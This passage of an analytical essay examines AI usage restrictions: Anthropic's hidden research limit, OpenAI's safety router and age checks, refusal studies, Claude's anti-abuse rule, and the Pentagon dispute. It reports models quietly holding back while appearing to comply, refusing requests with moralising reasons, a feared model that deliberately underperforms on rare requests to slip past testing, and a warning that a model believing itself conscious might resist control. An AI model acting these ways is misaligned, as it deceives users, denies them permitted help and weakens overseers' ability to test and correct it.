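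Notifications can't fully repair it, because users see them only when the company chooses to send them. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, pointed out that Anthropic had shown it was able and willing to alter its models silently to get the policy it wanted. He thought this strengthened the government's case in its separate dispute with Anthropic over military use. Goldman also recalls that developers had accused Anthropic earlier that year of quietly making changes that degraded Claude Code.

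### The leader's exemption

Anthropic's own staff could still use the model for AI research. Among its examples of internal use, Anthropic lists an investigation into a new way of steering a model. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, thought this exemption made the rule dangerous, because the company with the best model was using it to advance further while hindering everyone else. He concluded that this would push the technology forward and make power more unequal.

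Howard proposed the reverse, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. He wanted the company with the top-ranked model to stop using it for frontier research while everyone else kept access. He thought the frontier would then "by definition" stop advancing. That claim is too strong, because the leader could continue its research with older tools, and a competitor with access to the best model might overtake it and move the frontier. The duty to abstain would then pass to the new leader. Howard's plan would narrow the gap between companies and might slow the leader down, but it wouldn't stop progress.

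The plan also conflicts with Anthropic's concern, because the companies that caught up might have the weakest safeguards. Anthropic can argue that if it held back alone, a less careful developer would take the lead. This position is coherent, but it depends on Anthropic's judgement that its own safeguards are better than other developers', which Anthropic benefits from making. ASME got into trouble partly because its procedures let Hardin rule on a question in which he had an interest. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting an outside body decide which developers, including Anthropic, have adequate safeguards.

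Howard's proposal identifies a test of motive. By the logic of costly signals, a limit on Anthropic's own research would have been strong evidence that it wanted to slow AI development, because the company would have given up some of its own progress. The limit it chose affected 0.03 percent of traffic and hampered potential competitors, so it is almost no evidence of motive either way.

The reversal did not address this complaint, and others raised it later in the year. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because, The Next Web reported, the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

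### Sincere belief and good business

Ball was mainly concerned that the rule would weaken other people's arguments for AI safety. In a post that Goldman quotes, he wrote that it greatly strengthened the view that safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". This view was already common. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it was scaring politicians into making rules that suited it. Anthropic gave safety as the reason for the restriction and named competitors as its target, which was close to what such critics had predicted. If those critics then dismissed the warnings about biological weapons too, the rule might have reduced safety overall.

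According to Mowshowitz, Ball later gave Anthropic credit for correcting itself quickly, and he thought Fable 5's other safeguards were crude but basically necessary.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, similarly found limits on hacking and biological weapons well justified but thought Anthropic had used safety to hinder potential competitors. The field, Anthropic included, had grown out of research that others shared freely, such as the paper from his former team that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools, or Google forbidding people to use its search engine to research a better one.

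The comparison is effective, though Google does forbid customers of its AI services to use them to develop competing models. AI companies now treat this kind of condition as normal, even though it would seem outrageous in a search engine. They can reply that a search engine doesn't do its users' work for them, whereas Fable 5 might write a good part of a competitor's training software. Ng also warned more broadly that sudden changes like this one make developers wonder whether it is wise to build on any company's closed model.

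Thompson's criticism was the most interesting because he did not think Anthropic was lying. He didn't begrudge the company its wish not to help competitors. In his view, Anthropic's leaders really believe that they alone take the danger seriously enough, which lets them adopt one convenient policy after another without seeing a conflict of interest. He called it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that each of these policies also turns out to be good for business. He compared Anthropic to Apple, which has long presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and was often right. But a customer can do without a smartphone, and Thompson was much less comfortable with people so sure of their own good intentions building something that might rival the power of states.

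If Thompson is right, a sincere company may be harder to restrain than a cynical one, because it doesn't think of itself as breaking any rule. Users would then need outside checks on Anthropic even if they could settle the usual argument over whether it is sincere.

Safety and profit coincide less consistently at Anthropic than Thompson suggests. Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-owned companies may have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Thompson also suspected that Anthropic would eventually train its models on the customer data it retains for 30 days, because the data is so valuable. Anthropic's later plan to keep the data in accounts that customers control would make this harder. These cases don't disprove his account, because a company can make sacrifices in one area and help itself in another.

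Thompson and Mowshowitz disagreed about most of this, but both found the commercial motive acceptable in itself. Lambert also thought Anthropic was within its rights to protect its lead, but he complained in Interconnects that the company had mixed reasonable safety rules with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". Anthropic might have faced less criticism if it had described the limit from the start as a way to enforce its ban on competing models, with safety as an additional reason. Ng and Howard would still have objected, since they opposed the restriction however Anthropic explained it. So would Willison, who welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

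### Little evidence of lasting damage

It is not known whether Anthropic lost any customers over the episode. Nobody appears to have published a survey of AI researchers' trust in the company before and after June, or figures on how many of them switched to other models because of the limit.

Fable 5's usage figures would be hard to interpret in any case. The US government's order suspended access two days after the apology, and Poireault reported the model's return on 1 July. A researcher who left during those weeks might have been reacting to the hidden limit, the order, the other blocks or the price. The popularity of Chinese open models that year is just as hard to interpret, because they were also cheap.

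The best evidence of a lasting reaction concerns people who build open models. Lambert wrote that the rule had "galvanized" his peers, who now wanted even more to have models they could inspect and modify. Ng expected businesses and governments to invest more in alternatives, although he blamed the government's order as much as Anthropic. Both men had favoured open models long before June, so their statements show that supporters of open models had a new argument, but not that many people had joined them. Lambert saw companies' ability to treat users this way and still lead the market as a sign of concentrated power, so he evidently didn't expect many users to leave.

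The original story has outlasted the policy it described. On 27 November, more than five months after the reversal, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* reported the hidden version as though it were still in force.

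## Model switching, age checks and rules on conduct in chats

In September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that OpenAI was switching some of their messages from the model they had picked to another of its own models. Many were furious, although they could not point to a competitive motive the way critics of Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research later could.

### An announcement that few people connected with the change

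OpenAI had given some warning in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, which promised parental controls within a month and a new way of handling sensitive conversations. ChatGPT would pass some of them to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Reece (2025), a software developer who welcomed the plan, quoted its most important condition, that OpenAI would do this "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI gave the example of a user who showed signs of acute distress.

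Many subscribers cared which model they got. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August, users who preferred the older GPT-4o, often for its warmth, demanded it back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers. A few weeks later, some of them noticed that the tone of their GPT-4o conversations had changed.

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's own reconstruction, dates the router's discovery to 27 September. An investigation posted on X used technical data from ChatGPT to show that an "auto-switcher" was sending messages to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the company was testing a safety routing system. He said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that the system chose a model separately for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that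 ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

The accusation of secrecy was therefore half right. OpenAI had announced 25 days earlier that it would override users' choices, but it had not said when it would start, and the model users found was not the one it had given as an example. The Decoder also pointed out that Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" covered much more than acute distress. OpenAI could reply that distress was only an example, but a user who read the first post would have expected the system to step in during a crisis rather than a sad scene in a short story.

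Telling people only when they ask is poor notice as well, because they have to suspect a switch before they think of asking. Even a fairly accurate system will also interrupt long conversations often. Suppose it wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless messages, independently of one another. The chance of at least one needless switch in a conversation of 50 messages is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Someone who writes fiction with ChatGPT every evening will see the writing style change several times a week as the model switches, but a person asking for a recipe will probably never notice.

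### What subscribers objected to

TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and called the model menu "UI theater". The user argued that adults should be able to choose a model that suits their tolerance for risk. At the time, nobody could turn the system off.

*GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* is a customer's complaint on OpenAI's forum. The customer paid for GPT-4o but could not keep a conversation on it, which disrupted their projects. They asked whether OpenAI would add an opt-out or a way to lock the model. OpenAI's support staff had told them about the safety test, but they were not convinced that the switching was deliberate and still suspected a bug.

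Others objected to what the switch implied about them. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that some users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, although many experts and other users welcomed the safety features. These users were objecting to paternalism, or being restricted for their own good. Users can accept a block on writing malware without feeling judged, because it protects other people, but the routing system protected users from their own conversations because software had classified them as possibly not coping. A user who was coping well could find that insulting even if they thought OpenAI meant well.

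The best reply to them is that a person in a crisis may be least able to judge which model is good for them. A simple off switch would also fail the people the system was meant for, since people attached to GPT-4o would be among the first to use it. In another forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a participant told a critic that the critic might be able to steer GPT-4o safely but many people could not, and that some had used its storytelling to encourage dangerous delusions.

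### The lawsuit and the missing test

OpenAI had a serious reason to act. A week before the September announcement, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued the company in California. They alleged that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Reece regretted only that OpenAI had not introduced the new system earlier.

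The lawsuit also gave OpenAI a reason to protect itself, because a company that expects to defend its product in court benefits from showing that it intervened, even if the intervention does little good. The switching is therefore a weaker costly signal, since avoiding damages would save OpenAI money. Some subscribers suspected that they were getting an inferior model. Reasoning models generally cost more to run than ordinary chat models, which would be evidence against a plan to save money, but outsiders couldn't know what gpt-5-chat-safety cost.

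It is unknown whether the switching helped anyone. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. That is a large improvement, at least by OpenAI's own standards, but it came from retraining ChatGPT's default model, so it isn't evidence about whether moving people from one model to another helps.

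OpenAI could test the switching without putting anyone at risk. It could take messages that the system had flagged, have both models answer each one, and ask clinicians to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A clear result in favor of switching would give subscribers a better reason to accept it than Turley's assurance of "extra care". OpenAI does not appear to have published such a comparison.

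OpenAI did make the switching easier to see. By October its explanation, quoted in the forum thread about GPT-4o, mentioned a note reading "Used GPT-5" that sometimes appeared under a reply. The same month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He promised to relax most of the restrictions. But OpenAI does not seem to have offered the model lock that subscribers wanted, and in February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. That suggests the angriest users were a small group, though the figure excludes people who had already left in protest, and most free users couldn't choose GPT-4o.

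### How people judge a refusal

Researchers have studied reactions to refusals more carefully than reactions to switching. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarizes earlier user studies as showing that people generally prefer refusals that include an explanation and an alternative over bare refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested this in more detail, with 480 participants rating 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. The researchers had GPT-4o write five kinds of response to each request. The five kinds are shown here with an invented request for instructions on opening a locked filing cabinet.

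| Response | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | A statement that the model can't help |
| Refusal with an explanation | The same, with the reason that the cabinet may belong to someone else |
| Redirection | A suggestion to call a locksmith |
| Partial compliance | A general account of how such locks work, with no instructions and no mention of a refusal |
| Full compliance | Step-by-step instructions |

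Partial compliance did best among the four responses that held something back, reducing negative perceptions by more than half compared with a direct refusal. The form of the answer mattered more than the person's reason for asking, which made almost no difference.

People who rated one answer at a time preferred partial compliance, in which the model holds back without telling them. The researchers say this creates an "illusion of compliance". The preference is difficult to reconcile with the view that users want openness most, yet ChatGPT's users were angry when they learned that OpenAI had been switching models without telling them. Both reactions make sense, because a vague answer is pleasant to read and only somebody who later discovers a pattern of them has reason to feel deceived. An experiment on single answers can't measure that loss of trust, so a company that chose its refusals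 by user ratings alone might lose its users' trust later.

The wording of an explanation probably matters too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons models gave for refusing requests. The models gave an ethical reason in 70 percent of refusals, gave no reason in 23 percent, cited a policy in 6 percent and cited a lack of ability in 1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 percent of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals. The models seldom apologised or hedged.

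Refusing a request on ethical grounds implies that the request was wrong, and to some extent that the person was wrong to make it. A nurse who asks about overdoses and reads that the topic is harmful has in effect been reprimanded. If the model had answered that Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't allow it to discuss the topic, the nurse could have blamed the company. That answer is less flattering to the company but more accurate, since the company made the rule. The study examined what models wrote, not how readers felt about it, so the claim that policy-based refusals cause less offence still needs to be tested.

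### Checking who is an adult

OpenAI responded to adults who resented being treated like children by trying to identify which users were under 18. On 16 September 2025, before users discovered the model switching, Altman had set out a principle of treating "our adult users like adults", which would allow flirtatious conversation on request. OpenAI also planned to estimate from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they were under 18, and to give them a more restricted version if it was in doubt. In some cases or countries it might ask for an identity document. Altman acknowledged that this compromised adults' privacy but thought the tradeoff was worthwhile.

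OpenAI introduced the system in January 2026. It estimates a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed and the times of day when the user is active. If it mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can regain full access by sending a selfie to an outside verification company.

Age prediction should be wrong about a smaller share of the people it flags than a classifier that looks for hackers, because teenagers are much more common than hackers. If 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system flags 90 percent of them and 5 percent of the adults, it restricts 90 minors and 45 adults, so two thirds of the people it restricts are minors. But for a product with hundreds of millions of users, 5 percent of adults is millions of people, and defaulting to the restricted version in cases of doubt raises that percentage. Each adult flagged by mistake has to accept a teenager's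 version of ChatGPT or prove their age.

Proving one's age online carries a privacy risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor had used to review appeals about age. People who talk to ChatGPT about an illness or a failing marriage have more reason than most to keep their names from being linked to their conversations.

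Parents and officials, by contrast, wanted more protection for children. The Raines asked the court to order OpenAI to verify its users' ages, and the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry that September into how companion chatbots affect children. Age checks mostly inconvenience adults, who benefit little unless they have children, so adult users were unlikely to agree with parents and officials about how many mistakes were tolerable.

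Anthropic avoids part of this problem because its *Usage Policy* forbids erotic chats for users of any age, so the company doesn't need to check who is old enough for them. Adults keep their privacy but can't choose to have these chats. The policy counts anyone under 18 as a minor in every country, leaves the minimum age for Anthropic's own products to the company's terms of service, and requires businesses that offer Claude to minors to follow additional guidelines. Those businesses have to handle the age checks and the complaints.

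The competitive advantage from these measures is small, but it could grow. If governments made age checks compulsory, a company that had already built an age-prediction system would spend less to comply than a start-up would.

OpenAI has also begun to carry information from one conversation to another, because a question that looks harmless may be alarming if the same person talked about self-harm the day before. A model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. The notes should reduce both missed warnings and false alarms, since the system has more to go on than a single message. But users may confide less if they know that ChatGPT may keep a record of the most troubling things they tell it.

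### The rule against abusing Claude

On 12 November 2026, Anthropic began prohibiting users from engaging in "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This restriction has the least competitive value of any. It is the last of nine items in the usage policy's section on cruelty and psychological harm. The other eight mostly protect people from harms such as harassment and the promotion of suicide.

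Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gave five weeks' notice. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes Anthropic as saying the rule against such behavior was for "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research on models remain allowed, so a programmer can swear at Claude over a broken build and a novelist can write a torture scene.

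News reports differed on the penalty. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, wrote that users risked "getting booted", while Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, noted that the policy did not explicitly mention banning them. Claude mainly enforces the rule by ending the conversation, which it has been able to do in extreme cases since August 2025. But a ban is possible, because a general clause in the usage policy lets Anthropic warn anyone it suspects of any violation, or slow, suspend or end their access.

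Anthropic's reason is that Claude might matter morally. Kimmins quotes the company as "highly uncertain" about the moral status of Claude and other language models. If a ban on pointless cruelty hardly burdens users, even a small chance that Claude can suffer seems enough to justify the ban.

Critics mostly disputed the reason for the rule against abusing Claude, rather than the burden it put on users. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* compared swearing at Claude to swearing at a broken toaster, though its writer supported another part of the update, on human supervision of machines that Claude controls. Elgan (2026), in *Is AI conscious?*, joked that Anthropic's leaders would soon be chanting in robes in front of a server rack. He objected to a new rule protecting AI from users but approved of those that protect people.

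A more substantial objection is that the precaution could itself do harm. Harkness (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI*, worried that the rule encourages people to think of software as human, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reported similar warnings. Three weeks before the announcement, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who has led Microsoft's AI division, had gone further in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He argued that Anthropic was training Claude to expect that it might be conscious, and that a very capable system with this belief might act as if it were entitled to freedoms and become impossible to control.

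Suleyman also said flatly that AI systems do not feel or suffer. Nobody can justify that much certainty without an accepted test for consciousness. His warning about control doesn't depend on that claim, since a model could behave as though it had rights whether or not it felt anything. But the warning applies mainly to how Anthropic trains Claude, and a usage policy rule against gratuitous cruelty by customers adds little to that danger.

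Hardly any of these critics seem to have wanted to do what the rule forbids. They were judging Anthropic's beliefs. The people the rule restricts are few and unlikely to argue their case in public. The users with most at stake are those near the boundary, such as someone who vents at Claude every night during a bad month. Kimmins found it unclear how Anthropic would distinguish frustration from cruelty, and such a user might have a purpose that neither Claude nor Anthropic can discern. If Claude ends the conversation by mistake, the harm is small because the user can start another. Suspending the user's account would do much more harm, and the policy doesn't specify how many such conversations would lead to a suspension.

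## Limits on military use and the dispute with the US government

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, objected to Anthropic's rules. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human oversight. The government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Unlike a ChatGPT subscriber who disliked model switching, the government could retaliate as well as complain or leave.

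The dispute led to two lawsuits, which revealed the kind of emails and meetings that outsiders rarely learn about. The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. A month later, an appeals court in Washington considered many of the same events and ruled for the government.

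### Two bans in a military contract

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work with looser rules than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

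For a long time the Pentagon didn't seem to object to these bans. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements with the same maximum value, but Claude was reportedly the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

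Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans in Claude Gov's usage policy and could not see what the Pentagon typed, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the contract.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a department-wide rule.

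Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

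Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban meant that a company that sold boots to the army could no longer use Claude for its accounts. Hegseth also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

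Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on 2 March calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's formal letter that evening.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws. The Justice Department answered on 17 March that Anthropic's terms of service had "become unacceptable to the Executive Branch", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026).

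### The case for the government

The government's main argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Americans elect a president to command the armed forces and a Congress to write the laws on war and surveillance. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so anything those laws forbade would have stayed forbidden. Anthropic wanted to add two prohibitions of its own, and Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" doing so.

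Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, put this more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but complained that a supplier the military depends on had kept control over lawful military uses.

Dependence matters here because a commander can't easily replace a supplier in the middle of an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. If a missile were 15 minutes away, such a call could take up most of the time available to respond. Anthropic presumably meant the offer as a concession, but it gave Michael his best reason for claiming that the company wanted a role in operational decisions.

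Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation when speaking to a Pentagon software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. Still, an officer who heard about the question might reasonably have wondered how Anthropic would respond to the next operation.

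The government's last argument was that Anthropic could tamper with its product. Michael's memo warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into the next model before delivering it.

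That fear is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new Claude model before using it, but tests can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model deliberately held back on 1 request in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 random test requests would all miss this is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research later added to the fear. Anthropic had disclosed that limit, and it applied to a commercial service rather than to Claude Gov, but after June nobody could say that the company would never impose hidden limits.

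Any AI company could do the same, which is a problem for the government. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models, whose workings outsiders can't inspect. It said the difference was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic defended the ban on autonomous weapons mainly by warning about its product's limits. It had never trained or tested Claude for this use. Language models sometimes state false things confidently, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. If a system assessed 1,000 possible targets a day and got 1 percent wrong, it would make 10 mistakes a day, and a human reviewer who caught nine of them would reduce that to one.

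The ban on surveillance has a different basis. An agency may lawfully hold far more records about Americans than its staff could read, which has given people some privacy in practice, but a model can read all of them. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

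Anthropic's argument against letting Claude fire weapons is stronger than its argument against surveillance. A manufacturer knows better than its customers what its product can't do, so the military has good reason to listen when Anthropic calls Claude unfit to fire weapons, though a later model might be reliable enough. The objection to surveillance is largely a judgement about what the law ought to forbid. In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Many people would agree with him, but building Claude doesn't give him special authority on that question.

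Anthropic's simplest argument is that refusing to sell something doesn't overrule anybody. The Pentagon could buy a different model and use it for whatever the law allowed. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and Anthropic never disputed this. The argument is weaker in the short run, because Claude was already in use on classified systems and Hegseth thought the transition to another supplier might take six months. South Africa had a similar problem with the firm that paid out its welfare grants, although that firm was exploiting the state's dependence, while Anthropic offered to help end the Pentagon's.

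### One dispute, two rulings

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A defence procurement law that dates from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk, as the law defines it | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the government's measures | 8 April: the court let the designation stand for the time being |
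| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it publicly | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, the government should have heard it first | Yes, the Pentagon notified it promptly and let it contest the decision |

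The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the older definition, which Congress wrote with attacks on military systems in mind. The newer law doesn't require an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

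The judges also read the same events differently. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas relied on Claude having refused government users' requests more than once. Lin discussed one such episode, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and no evidence suggested that the agency was unhappy with the result. Katsas described the executive's question about the military operation as a dispute over what the contract allowed, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin considered it a single remark and saw no evidence of what had worried the executive.

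Lin concluded in effect that national security was a pretext. The government had kept negotiating with a company it called a saboteur. In April it discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was already using the model. Michael also complained repeatedly in his memo about Anthropic's statements to the press. This is fairly strong evidence that the government wanted to punish a critic, although it may also have distrusted the company.

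The two majority judges in Washington, both Trump appointees, deferred more to the Pentagon. In April the court had weighed Anthropic's possible losses, which it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against interfering with military supplies during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, said, "I don't see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She dissented in September.

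For now, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had overturned similar rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

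### What the refusal cost

Anthropic put a lot of money at risk, including hundreds of millions of dollars in the near term, according to its complaint. It later told Lin that, if the measures stood in full, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. One partner with a contract worth millions a year had already switched to a competitor's model for its US Food and Drug Administration work. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried or confused about dealing with it.

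These estimates come from a company that was asking a court for help and had good reason to make the harm look large. The refusal's value as a costly signal depends on the loss Anthropic expected when it refused. Hegseth had already spelled out most of the penalty, so Amodei knew the refusal could be expensive, but he may have expected a court to block the penalty. If he saw a one in four chance of losing $2 billion, the expected loss was $500 million.

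The government treated the refusal as self-promotion. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations, and Hegseth called its position "corporate virtue-signaling". A company that markets itself as careful does gain something from a public fight with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, and customers who dislike the administration might well have signed up in sympathy.

At an assumed $20 a month each, Anthropic would have needed more than eight million new subscribers who stayed for a full year to replace the larger loss of $2 billion. A surge in downloads would be poor evidence that it had found them, because many people who install a free app never pay for it. Replacing the $200 million agreement alone would have taken about 420,000 subscribers who stayed for the agreement's two years. The cynical explanation is therefore plausible for the first months of the dispute,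 when Anthropic was risking a contract, but much less so after 24 February, when it was risking its business with the whole federal government and its contractors.

Anthropic could also have deleted the two bans and kept selling Claude without losing any practical control, because it couldn't enforce them or detect violations. Doing so would have angered its employees and some of its customers, which gave it a commercial reason to refuse, but a company that cared only about money would probably have taken the deal. Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of sincerity than its limit on AI research, because that limit mostly hampered potential competitors, while a competitor was the most likely to benefit from the refusal.

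### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. It presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause, since Hegseth's January order required one in all such contracts. In a memo to employees that day, which leaked within a week, Amodei criticized the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on. He called it "safety theater" and dismissed much of what the two had said about it as "straight up lies".

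Amodei was attacking a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss, so his description calls for some caution. A layer of this kind would normally be a safety classifier. If OpenAI controls the layer and can use it to block requests, OpenAI has more practical power over the Pentagon than Anthropic ever got from two sentences in a contract. That would be an odd result for a government that didn't want its suppliers to hold a veto. If the layer can't block anything the Pentagon considers lawful, Amodei's phrase was harsh but fair.

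Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case on 13 March, two weeks after the deal. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" about AI's dangers. It takes some courage to support a competitor against a government that is also your employer's customer. But 38 people are a tiny part of the industry's workforce, and they were defending the freedom to argue for such limits more than the two limits themselves.

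The same is true of much of Anthropic's other support. The D.C. Circuit lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and investors, and one supporting the government, from Thayer. Trade associations of government contractors also supported Anthropic because they feared that the government could penalise their members in the same way. A contractor can be appalled by the penalty and still think that Anthropic should have accepted the Pentagon's terms. The briefs are therefore good evidence that many organisations rejected the punishment, but rather weak evidence that they accepted Anthropic's rule.

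### Sincere, but by what right?

Some of the most serious critics in this dispute did not doubt Anthropic's sincerity, which is what most arguments about usage restrictions are about. Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of "duplicity", but in a private meeting three days earlier he had reportedly called its concerns understandable and objected only to giving a supplier a veto. If that report is accurate, better evidence of Anthropic's good faith would not have changed his mind.

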